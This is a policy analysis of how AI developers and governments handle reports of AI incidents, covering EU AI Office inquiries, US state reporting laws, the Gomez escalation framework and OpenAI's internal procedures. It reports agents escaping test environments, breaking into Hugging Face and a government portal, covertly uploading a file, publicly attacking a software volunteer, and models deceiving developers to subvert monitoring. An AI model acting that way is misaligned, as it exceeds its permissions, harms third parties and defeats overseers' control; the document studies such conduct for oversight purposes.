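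No court has ruled on the question. The Commission has started by requesting information under powers it gained on 2 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. Some requests covered copyright and training data. Others, sent to developers of the most advanced models, covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

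In October the AI Office turned to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the office judged the documents insufficient. On 6 November it sent the two companies more questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* lists them: how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

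ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports how Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the second round of questions to reporters in Lisbon. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

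By early December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, which could begin that month or slip to January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The sources also said it might get around the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If it does, the case may do more to clarify how companies should contain models than when they should report an escape.

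### What Singapore and Australia have asked for

Singapore has asked for faster reporting than the EU's deadlines require. K. Shanmugam, its coordinating minister for national security, said on 13 October that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events as they happened. The Straits Times reported that this was a response to the Medicare case.

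OpenAI appeared to agree two days later. Chris Lehane promised that the company would alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore immediately once it was confident that it had identified an incident. Shanmugam and Lehane may mean times weeks apart when they say "immediately". If OpenAI had become confident late enough, it could describe even its September email to Australia as immediate notice, although Lehane did not defend that delay. He also said that in the review that found the Medicare access, AI sifted through 50 petabytes of data and flagged material for people to examine. A company reviewing that much data may have many weak suspicions at once, so its promise depends heavily on what it means by "confident".

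Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to the delay and to OpenAI's use of a public mailbox. An earlier message to the same address might have been no more effective, so a rule for early reports needs to name a recipient who is ready to act on them.

Neither demand had produced a binding deadline by mid-October. Lehane said that OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one, and the company was still working with Australia on recommendations for formal reporting protocols. Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore that includes technical exchanges on incident response. Lehane wants common international standards, similar to those for reporting software flaws, but would let each government choose its own deadline. That would suit countries that want a full analysis first, but a developer whose model has interacted with systems in six countries might then face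 six different deadlines.

### Triggers that fire before harm

The Act's definition of a serious incident mostly requires that somebody has already suffered harm, and so do the American state laws on AI incidents. Gomez and colleagues propose some triggers that don't require harm. Their framework sets out eight criteria for when an AI incident needs an international response, which is a narrower question than when to tell a regulator. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, describes the same framework for a wider readership, so the two publications are one proposal.

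An assessor applies the criteria in order, first judging whether AI was a causal factor, and with what confidence, then removing cases that existing rules exclude, such as military ones. The third criterion requires immediate escalation, even before harm occurs, if a model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone or something has taken a model's weights, or if the developer has lost control of the model.

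For other incidents, the assessor next asks whether several happened within a set period, share a root cause and should count together. The assessor then considers the kind of harm, its severity on a five-level scale, whether containing the incident needs more than one country, and whether permanent damage in one country affects others. The last criterion covers near misses that expose a weakness elsewhere. Finally, the assessor escalates the incident, issues an alert (sharing information or offering help), or discards it.

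Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify acting before harm occurs: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the early danger and the resulting damage. When model weights are stolen, for example, the developer may see the copying but never learn what the thief does with the model. If a rule requires reports only after harm is confirmed, the first person able to report the theft may never have to do so.

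The framework was tested on ten documented incidents. For each one, the test checked whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. Details such as the number of countries affected were then changed to see when the result would change. Five incidents would have led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action.

The framework did well on sudden, severe events in which AI had an identifiable role. Its criteria triggered immediate escalation for a spying campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's coding tool against critical infrastructure in several countries. They also produced an alert for Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database with about 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm had followed, but an attacker could have caused a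 great deal.

Harms that build up from small events were harder to classify. At its peak, Grok's image feature was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues would score a single image at 2 or 3 out of 5, which is too low to escalate, but they say the images taken together reach 4 or 5. Yet they report that the incident reached only level 3 in any one category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions, because distress and loss of dignity do not fit those descriptions well. Their "escalate" result therefore seems to rest partly on their judgment that the case was obviously serious. That judgment is reasonable, but another assessor using the same scale might have stopped at an alert.

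Psychological harm from chatbots is harder still, since it has no clear starting point. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that figure counts as an incident, staff will have to escalate it every week, and people will soon ignore the reports. If it doesn't, no one will escalate the problem at all. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or spread of such harm. Companies would first have to agree on what to count and then count it continuously, and too few incidents have been recorded so far to establish a reliable baseline.

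In one of the three discarded cases, Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, and nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Help with such a weapon is one of the triggers for immediate escalation, but the case failed the first criterion because the cause was unknown. The framework doesn't require confirmed harm, but it does require some confidence that AI played a part. A developer with a transcript of the conversation could meet that test, while police with only a suspect and physical evidence might not.

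In another, OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The assessors discarded it because AI had been a possible means of detecting the danger and not a cause of it. This follows from the rules they set themselves, but it leaves out one of the clearest examples of a warning that stayed inside a company. (The third was military targeting.)

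The test has other limits, some of which Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. It covered only ten cases, the same people designed and applied the criteria, and the walkthroughs involved judgment calls. They also chose mostly events already known as incidents, so the test can show what a trigger would miss but not how often it would raise a false alarm.

### A short notice and a wider circle of readers

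*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), from the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, makes a related argument from American law. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face break-in met all these conditions, and think OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it in any of the three states.

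They object that determining whether these conditions are met often requires an investigation. Whether a model deceived its developer may depend on what it tried to hide, and whether catastrophic risk has increased may depend on how good the test environment was. They argue that reporting is meant to produce this information, so a law should not require this information before the first report.

The proposed reporting duty would cover whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. It would also apply to models that the company uses only internally. To limit the burden, the company could first send a simple notice if a full report would interfere with containment, then provide details after the event is over or when officials ask.

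However, Arnold and Llerena would reserve the fastest reporting for a small group of the most severe incidents, and they put events like the Hugging Face break-in among those that may allow a more relaxed timetable. A slower report might be enough for a government that wants to learn from the event, but Hugging Face needed to know at once whose agents were in its systems. A single deadline is unlikely to suit both purposes, so a company may need to call the victim immediately and give the regulator a fuller account later.

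Arnold and Llerena also want states to share reports with governors, legislatures and the federal government. A state office with little authority may receive a warning it cannot use, and some state laws restrict its power to pass the information on. They point to Article 78(5) of the EU Act, which allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. Where appropriate, governments could then warn the public or companies that use the same vulnerable software.

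Sharing reports widely would have been useful in 2026, when a report to one authority might have helped others recognise similar behaviour. But it weakens the claim that a company can easily withdraw a mistaken report. If a suspicion reaches an AI Office, four ministries and two allied governments, each must also receive the correction, and someone must check that they have read it. Wide sharing is easier to defend for a technical warning, such as a flaw that lets models escape a common type of test environment, than for an unproven claim that a named company's model attacked a named hospital.

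### Vague triggers and events without a category

Someone who accepts the case for reporting on suspicion still has to tell engineers what to report. The terms "loss of control" and "reasonable likelihood" leave an engineer a good deal to interpret. Gomez and colleagues make a similar complaint about the Act's category for infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. Before a developer could use it, someone would have to list the obligations, decide what infringes each one and work out which signs would appear in the developer's data.

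Precise numerical thresholds fix this, but they can exclude serious incidents. One category in California's law requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Gomez and colleagues describe a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but falls below both figures. A company could instead list observable signs in advance, such as any connection from a sealed test environment to an outside address. The engineer could check for these signs without a lawyer, although the list would also flag connections that colleagues had left open by mistake.

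A list of reportable events can only include those that somebody has thought of. In one of the cases that led to an alert, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so it was unclear who should have reported what.

The German wiki is also an awkward case because none of the four deadlines in the Code clearly applies. OpenAI's agents did not need to break in to post there, nobody died, and it is doubtful that damage to a little-used website counts as serious harm to property. OpenAI did send the Commission a report, so someone at the company evidently thought the event warranted one.

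## The case for confirming an incident before telling outsiders

In its most careful form, the case for confirming first is that a company should finish the checks that take minutes or hours before it alarms anyone outside, and should never present a guess about the cause as a finding. In the invented case, someone would phone the colleague and compare the engineer's log with the firewall's record before anyone called the hospital. People can hold this view without defending the four weeks OpenAI spent on the Medicare access before it wrote to Australia.

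Checks like these can prevent bad mistakes. In November 2011, a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported that hackers in Russia had broken into a water utility's control system and burned out a pump, and the report leaked to the press. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security then found no evidence of a break-in. The login from Russia belonged to a contractor who had been travelling there, and a phone call to him would probably have settled the matter.

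First explanations may be even less reliable when the suspected cause is a group of AI agents. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders treated the takeover of their server as a software fault, so if they had warned outsiders that day, they would not have mentioned agents working together.

A false report can also hurt whoever it names. If people hear that a model has been inside a hospital's network, patients may stay away, and the hospital may pay investigators to look for an intruder who was never there. Early details can also help attackers, because someone who reads how a model got into a government portal can learn to do the same. Each additional reader adds some risk until the agency repairs the portal.

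These last two points are better arguments against publishing than against a private call. Patients will not hear about a call to the hospital's security team, and the owner of a flawed system needs the details of the flaw more than anyone else.

A more serious reason to confirm an incident first is that unverified reports take up the recipient's time. An official who receives a log entry with no explanation has to decide what to do without the developer's transcripts, and an office that receives hundreds of such entries will read each one less carefully. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has said that some governments want a deep analysis first, but he named none of them in the remarks The Straits Times reported. Australia had complained about being told late, and Singapore had asked companies to share details immediately. Some officials may well prefer a finished analysis, but OpenAI benefits if people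 believe that many do.

### OpenAI's confidence rule

Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert organisations immediately once it was confident of an incident, and said the company already does this. He conceded that "we should have been a lot faster and a lot quicker on that" when discussing the Australian incident, which OpenAI had identified in August.

Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on when its staff became confident, which is hard to tell. The rule allowed the delay if they were not confident until September, but not if they were confident in August and waited anyway. The company said it wanted to finish investigating first, which suggests they were confident in August. OpenAI seems to have treated a complete account as part of being confident.

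OpenAI had applied a lower standard in July, when it concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face the same day. The rule would be more useful if OpenAI specified what it has to be confident of. One log and one transcript may be enough to show that a model reached someone's system, but working out how it got in and everything it read could take a month.

OpenAI's publicity practice partly addresses the worry about naming. Lehane said that the company lets organisations affected by its continuing review decide whether to be named publicly, and otherwise publishes a general account of what it found and did. A hospital phoned on Friday night about an unconfirmed incident could therefore choose not to be named.

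### A procedure written for software flaws

Lehane compared the norms he wants with those for reporting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's written procedure for such reports, its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), covers flaws that its staff or AI tools find in other people's software.

First, OpenAI confirms the security impact of the finding. Its report typically describes what an attacker could do, which versions of the software have the flaw and, where possible, how to reproduce it. A security engineer then reviews the report for accuracy, reproducibility and quality. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer does the review. If an automated system found it, an engineer must look at the report before it leaves the company. A programme manager coordinates the disclosures and keeps the records. OpenAI generally sends the report privately, through whatever channel the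 software's maker prefers, and usually publishes only with the maker's consent.

The company doesn't commit to strict publication timelines. It may publish without consent if there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, if the maker cannot be reached or is unlikely to act, or if the law requires it. It also reserves the right to depart from the policy.

Confirming a flaw before telling outsiders is sensible when nobody has exploited it, because the flaw will still be there while engineers test it on their own copy of the software. A software maker that receives many reports also benefits from filtering out the wrong ones, especially when AI tools can produce them in large numbers.

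The situation is different in most of these respects when an agent has already entered somebody's system. The developer cannot reproduce the intrusion without breaking in again, and much of the evidence is in the victim's logs. A stolen password may still work while a second engineer checks the first one's draft. The developer's interests also change. A company can expect thanks for finding a flaw, and OpenAI's policy provides for crediting its own security research team, but a company can expect questions from lawyers if its model broke into a system.

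Some of the procedure could still apply. A second engineer can read a log entry in an hour and may notice that the logging tool has produced phantom entries before. A private channel and a single coordinator would also help. OpenAI reported the server flaw to JFrog in July, one day after opening the incident, so the checks need not take weeks.

The choice of channel transfers less well from flaw reports to incidents. For a flaw report, the inbox an organisation has set up for outsiders is usually the right address. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went to such an inbox and read like a flaw report. OpenAI may not have been following this policy, but a company that handles an intrusion as a vulnerability disclosure is likely to write a similar email.

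### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on how much a developer must know about an incident before reporting it to a government. All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

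- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised.
- The developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

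A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The chapter of SB 53 that protects employees, as FindLaw reproduces it, defines the term slightly more broadly, so stolen weights count even if they lead only to property damage.

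New York and Illinois use the same four kinds. Their ordinary deadlines are much shorter than California's, and the wording that starts them differs.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Now | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
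| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts it | "discovering the critical safety incident" | "a determination" that one has occurred, or facts sufficient for "a reasonable belief" | Facts sufficient for "a reasonable belief" |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovery | 24 hours from discovery | 24 hours from discovery |
| Highest penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
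| State's first summary of incidents due | 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

New York changed the trigger for its 72-hour reporting deadline before the law reached its final form. As first passed, the law started the clock when the developer learned of an incident or of facts supporting a reasonable belief in one, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. When the governor signed it, Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* described the deadline as running from "determining" that an incident had occurred, and noted that it had been one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. The governor later signed an amendment, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, identifies as the final version. The Assembly's bill for that amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety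 and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains both triggers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amended law's 24-hour duty and its provision for amended reports in the same terms as the bill.

The Illinois text is easier to trace. The bill the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has only the reasonable-belief trigger. LegiScan's bill history, *IL SB0315*, lists no later amendment in the House, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same trigger for the Act the governor signed on 6 July 2026.

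### When each deadline starts

The difference in wording could matter more than the difference between 72 hours and 15 days. Suppose the model in the engineer's test has changed a medication record at the hospital. At noon on Saturday, the hospital tells the company that the change has injured a patient, and the transcript shows that the model made the change. At noon the following Friday, the company's lawyers formally conclude that this was a loss of control causing bodily injury.

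In Illinois, the company has to report by noon on Tuesday, whatever the lawyers' timetable, because by Saturday it had facts that would give a reasonable person that belief.

New York's deadline is probably the same. But the bill joins its two triggers with "or" and doesn't say that the earlier one controls, so the company might argue that it can count from the formal determination and report on the second Monday. A court might well reject this reading, because it would make the reasonable-belief trigger nearly pointless. Illinois avoided the argument by leaving out the word "determination".

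California gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but the law's list of definitions doesn't include "discovering". If the company discovered the incident when it learned of the injury, the report is due 15 days later. If it discovered the incident only when its lawyers finished, the report is due three weeks after the hospital's call. The missing definition gives a company a good deal of room to confirm an incident first, and a slow investigation gives it more.

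The 24-hour duty may apply in all three states if the medication records are still wrong and other patients are in danger. The company would then have to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. None of these reporting provisions requires the company to tell the hospital.

None of the laws requires a finished investigation either, and California's SB 53 addresses several of the usual reasons for waiting. The form that the state's office must provide covers the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company may file an amended report when it learns more. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest early report that turns out to be wrong should not expose the company to a penalty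 under that rule. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests, and officials must strongly consider security and trade secrets before passing them on.

One item on the form, the reasons an event qualifies, does favour waiting. To give those reasons, somebody has to compare the event with the four definitions, which can be most of the work.

### A breakout in which nobody is hurt

Now suppose the model reached the hospital's network on Friday night, copied forty megabytes of appointment records and stopped. The hospital confirms this on Saturday. Nobody is injured, and the hospital spends $200,000 on investigators and new passwords.

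The first kind of incident doesn't apply because nobody took or changed the model's weights, and even that would count only if it resulted in death or bodily injury. The second doesn't apply because $200,000 is far below the billion-dollar threshold. The company arguably did lose control of the model, which is the third kind, but no injury followed.

The remaining question is whether the model deceived anyone. It may not have if it simply used a connection that a colleague had left open. If it disguised its traffic to get past the company's monitoring, the company has to ask whether the test was designed to elicit such behaviour. A test of hacking ability is designed to elicit attacks on dummy computers, which is not obviously the same as deceiving the people who run the test. The company then has to decide whether the incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and two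 competent people could easily disagree about that.

So the company probably has no duty to report the break-in in any of the three states, although it knows almost everything about what happened. Better evidence would not change this, because the break-in is not severe enough to meet the reporting threshold.

The 24-hour duty has a related gap. It applies when a developer discovers that an existing *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose the model is in the hospital's medication system on Friday night and could harm a patient at any moment. Until it harms someone, the event can qualify as a critical safety incident only under the deception category. On a literal reading, the fastest duty in these laws therefore often begins after the first injury, when a warning is much less useful. It would be very wrong for a company to wait for the legal trigger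 in such a case, even though the statute would allow it.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, includes a table that shortens the fourth kind of incident to a model's deceptive subversion of its developer's controls. The table leaves out the condition about catastrophic risk, so an engineer who relied on it would report more than the law requires. But she could apply it without waiting for a lawyer, and it may be the better test for reports inside the company.

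New York's original law would have covered more incidents. Mondaq lists a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" among its examples of a safety incident, provided the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. National Law Review adds the escape of model weights and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The hospital break-in might have met that definition, and the forty megabytes alone might have supported a reasonable belief that it did. The amendment kept the 72-hour deadline but applied it to fewer incidents. This probably spared companies many reports of minor oddities, but probably also excluded most of the breakouts that people have worried about since.

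### California's reports and the missing federal duty

No breakout up to the end of November had clearly met the state definitions, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank. California's law is the only one of the three in force, but without a clear case it is hard to tell whether the state's reporting system works.

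The Office of Emergency Services must give developers and the public a way to report incidents, and must review developers' reports. Outsiders cannot read the reports. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first anonymised summary, and lists no earlier filing. If the summary describes no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened, serious events fell outside the definitions, or companies failed to report them. The summary would be more informative if it gave the number of reports that the office received and judged not to qualify.

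The consequences of a report are also unclear, and the public may never see it, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The section of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, lets the office pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, but it doesn't require the office to contain an incident or warn a victim.

No federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta. Securities and data-breach rules may still require disclosure in some cases. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, so it is difficult to apply when a model acted by itself. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass anything similar, Capitol News Illinois reported.

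All three states have left room for a federal rule. California's office, for example, may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting requirement if the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard would break state law if it failed to meet it. Voluntary federal guidance might therefore become binding on such a developer, but only if it included strict enough reporting standards.

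### The chats before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The incident that most challenges the policy of confirming first involved a user's plans rather than a model's actions. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged an account whose owner had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

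The company said the account had not met its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. That threshold depends on evidence and timing as well as the severity of the harm. Everyone in the discussion would have agreed that a shooting is grave, but they disagreed about whether the conversations were enough to act on.

There are good reasons to set that threshold high. Many people write about violence without intending any, including novelists and angry teenagers. A mistaken referral can send armed police to a family's home, and a later correction cannot undo that. The company also has to apply the same rule to every account its systems flag, and nearly all of those users will never hurt anyone.

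But OpenAI could not have learned much more by waiting. Its staff could reread the conversations, but they could not visit the house or ask whether there were guns in it. The police had been to the family's home before over mental-health concerns, and had once removed guns and later returned them. If OpenAI had called in June, the police might still have found no grounds to act, but they could have considered the conversations alongside what they already knew. Closing the account also meant that OpenAI could no longer see what the user wrote there, so it was less likely to see the evidence that would have met its own threshold.

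Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. A user no longer has to discuss a target, a method and a time, and OpenAI said it would have referred this account under the new rule. The change mainly lowers the evidence threshold, because a person planning an attack may never type those details. It will also send the police to some people who were never going to attack anyone. Outsiders can't judge whether the new threshold is right without knowing how many accounts OpenAI refers and how many of those referrals the police find groundless.

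## The case for leaving the sorting to the developer and its board

When OpenAI's employees argued about the Tumbler Ridge account, they had read its conversations, which the police had not. People who would leave the sorting to the developer think its staff normally have evidence that outsiders lack. Staff hold the transcripts, know the purpose of each test and can ask the colleague who built it. In this view, they should judge how serious a report is and who else needs to hear it, while executives and directors make sure they judge well.

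In one of the six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a model used Python code to answer a question about the sizes of lakes, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. When the user asked for a source, the model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it, and did not tell the user. In a network log, this would look much like the theft of confidential data. A regulator who has only the log could not tell the difference, but someone who can open the file and read the model's reasoning could do so in minutes.

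Automated monitoring makes the problem larger. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build software on its models, warns that a flag means only that someone should review what the agent did. A flag doesn't establish that the agent acted against its instructions, and the monitor can flag legitimate activity or miss a real problem. A company that forwarded every flag to officials would also send them transcripts that may contain customers' private data.

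Another argument is that sorting reports makes managers answerable for their judgment. A manager who must pass on every doubtful report can treat her job as finished once she has sent the email, but if she has to decide what the report means, someone can later ask her to explain her decision. Shareholders can seek that explanation in court in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies.

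### Three procedures at OpenAI

If the engineer with the forty megabytes worked at OpenAI, her message could trigger three procedures. The AI Safety Incident Response Plan is for deciding whether an event is an incident and for containing it. The Raising Concerns Policy is for employees who think the company is not giving a safety problem enough attention. The misalignment reporting framework is for deciding what to tell the public.

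OpenAI summarises its incident plan in its Frontier Governance Framework. Response teams look for the root cause, scope and impact of an incident and act to contain it if necessary. The company then works on longer-term fixes. Besides any legal duty to report, it considers whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", which would presumably include a call to the hospital. A separate plan may cover some cybersecurity incidents, so staff may have to work out early which plan applies.

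In the summary, staff investigate and repair the damage, then use what they learned to prepare a report to the authorities. OpenAI promises to meet the legal deadlines, but this order suits a 15-day deadline better than a 24-hour one.

OpenAI handles uncertainty more cautiously elsewhere in the same document. It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a dangerous level of capability, without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. The incident summary contains no similar rule. An equivalent rule would treat a grave report as an incident until someone shows that it isn't one. Applying it to every flag would take a lot of work, but it might be manageable for the few reports that involve a hospital or a weapon.

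Suppose the engineer's manager tells her that the log is probably wrong and she should leave it until Monday. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), she can take the matter further if she reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, without having to show that an incident occurred. OpenAI prefers staff to discuss such concerns as part of their normal work, because resolving them "can be a high context endeavor". But she can go to the Compliance team at any time, or use the team's Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports.

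Compliance then reviews the concern with experts on the subject to check whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. It may conclude that this is the case, or it may escalate the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says the review is not a formal investigation.

This kind of review could catch some mistakes. When OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board. If somebody had raised a concern in time, a reviewer who asked what those leaders knew might have discovered this. The review would have helped much less in the Tumbler Ridge case, assuming the leaders who decided against calling the police had the authority to do so and an adequate account of the conversations. The reviewer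 would then have found that they made the decision properly, regardless of what happened afterwards.

Another problem is that the policy gives timelines for reports of misconduct but not for safety concerns. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, counts these timelines among the policy's improvements. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises to tell the employee when the review has ended, without saying how long that may take. The engineer would therefore know when to expect an answer if she accused a colleague of deliberately breaking a safety policy, but not if she suspected that a model was inside a hospital's network. AIWI also finds it unclear whether the experts whom Compliance consults work for OpenAI or come from outside.

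### OpenAI's disclosure tracks

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced the framework for deciding what to publish about misalignment. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that investigators assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether the case affected anyone outside the company and whether the public should hear about it. They then put the case on one of three tracks.

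| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving a third party | No fixed date |

OpenAI's severity threshold is low. A case can qualify without causing harm or forming part of a wider pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI also says it favours transparency when it is unsure how much a case matters. On severity, then, its voluntary rule covers more than the law does. For example, a break-in at a hospital that injured nobody would probably qualify, even though it would probably fall outside all three state laws.

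But the cases with a victim are likely to take longest. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the largest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). If the engineer flags her log on a Friday and the case needs little investigation, a target of six business days falls 10 calendar days later, and a target of twelve falls 18 days later. If the log shows a hospital's address, the case may have no target at all.

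OpenAI can issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, although security or legal obligations may still require it to withhold details. The larger track can include notifying a third party, but the published targets apply only to telling the public, so there is no deadline for telling the person who most needs the information.

The targets also depend on when the count begins. If it starts when investigators choose a track rather than when the employee flags the case, a company could spend weeks sorting cases and still publish them all on time.

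Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a flagged case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. An employee who wants a case disclosed and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, but those leaders may have more reason than the safety staff to worry about bad publicity.

OpenAI has been fairly candid about its earlier practice. It described its past disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" and said it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report. The oldest of the six cases dates from October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI published it, yet *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six as behaviour OpenAI had observed in the last six months. These statements could both be true if staff discovered an old case late. Readers outside OpenAI cannot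 tell whether the delay came mainly from monitoring, because staff found the case late, or from deciding what to do, because they had known about it since October.

### What other developers publish

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The companies largely decide how much detail to include, and they may remove passages to protect trade secrets or security. Several had published safety policies before the law took effect, and those policies cover quite different things. A dash in the table is not evidence about a company's practice.

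| Policy | What it sends upward | Who handles it | Who else hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Possible breaches of the policy, which staff can report anonymously | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The board gets updates on substantial cases and trends; reports about the officer's own conduct can go to a director |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 2.0 (February 2025) | Signs that a model is nearing a dangerous level of capability | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | Governments, if a capability poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |
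| Meta's Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 (February 2025) | Risk assessments of models | A leadership team that can approve a release or require more safeguards | – |
| xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Imminent threats of a significantly harmful event | "Risk owners" responsible for particular areas | Law enforcement, immediately |

All four companies revise these policies often, so a 2025 version may be out of date, but the differences between them are still useful. Anthropic's policy gives employees the clearest route to a director, but only for reporting breaches of the company's own policy. A model that gets into a hospital's network might not breach that policy. The Google DeepMind and Meta policies mostly concern what a model could do, which staff learn from planned tests. A report that a model has already done something is unplanned and usually comes with less evidence.

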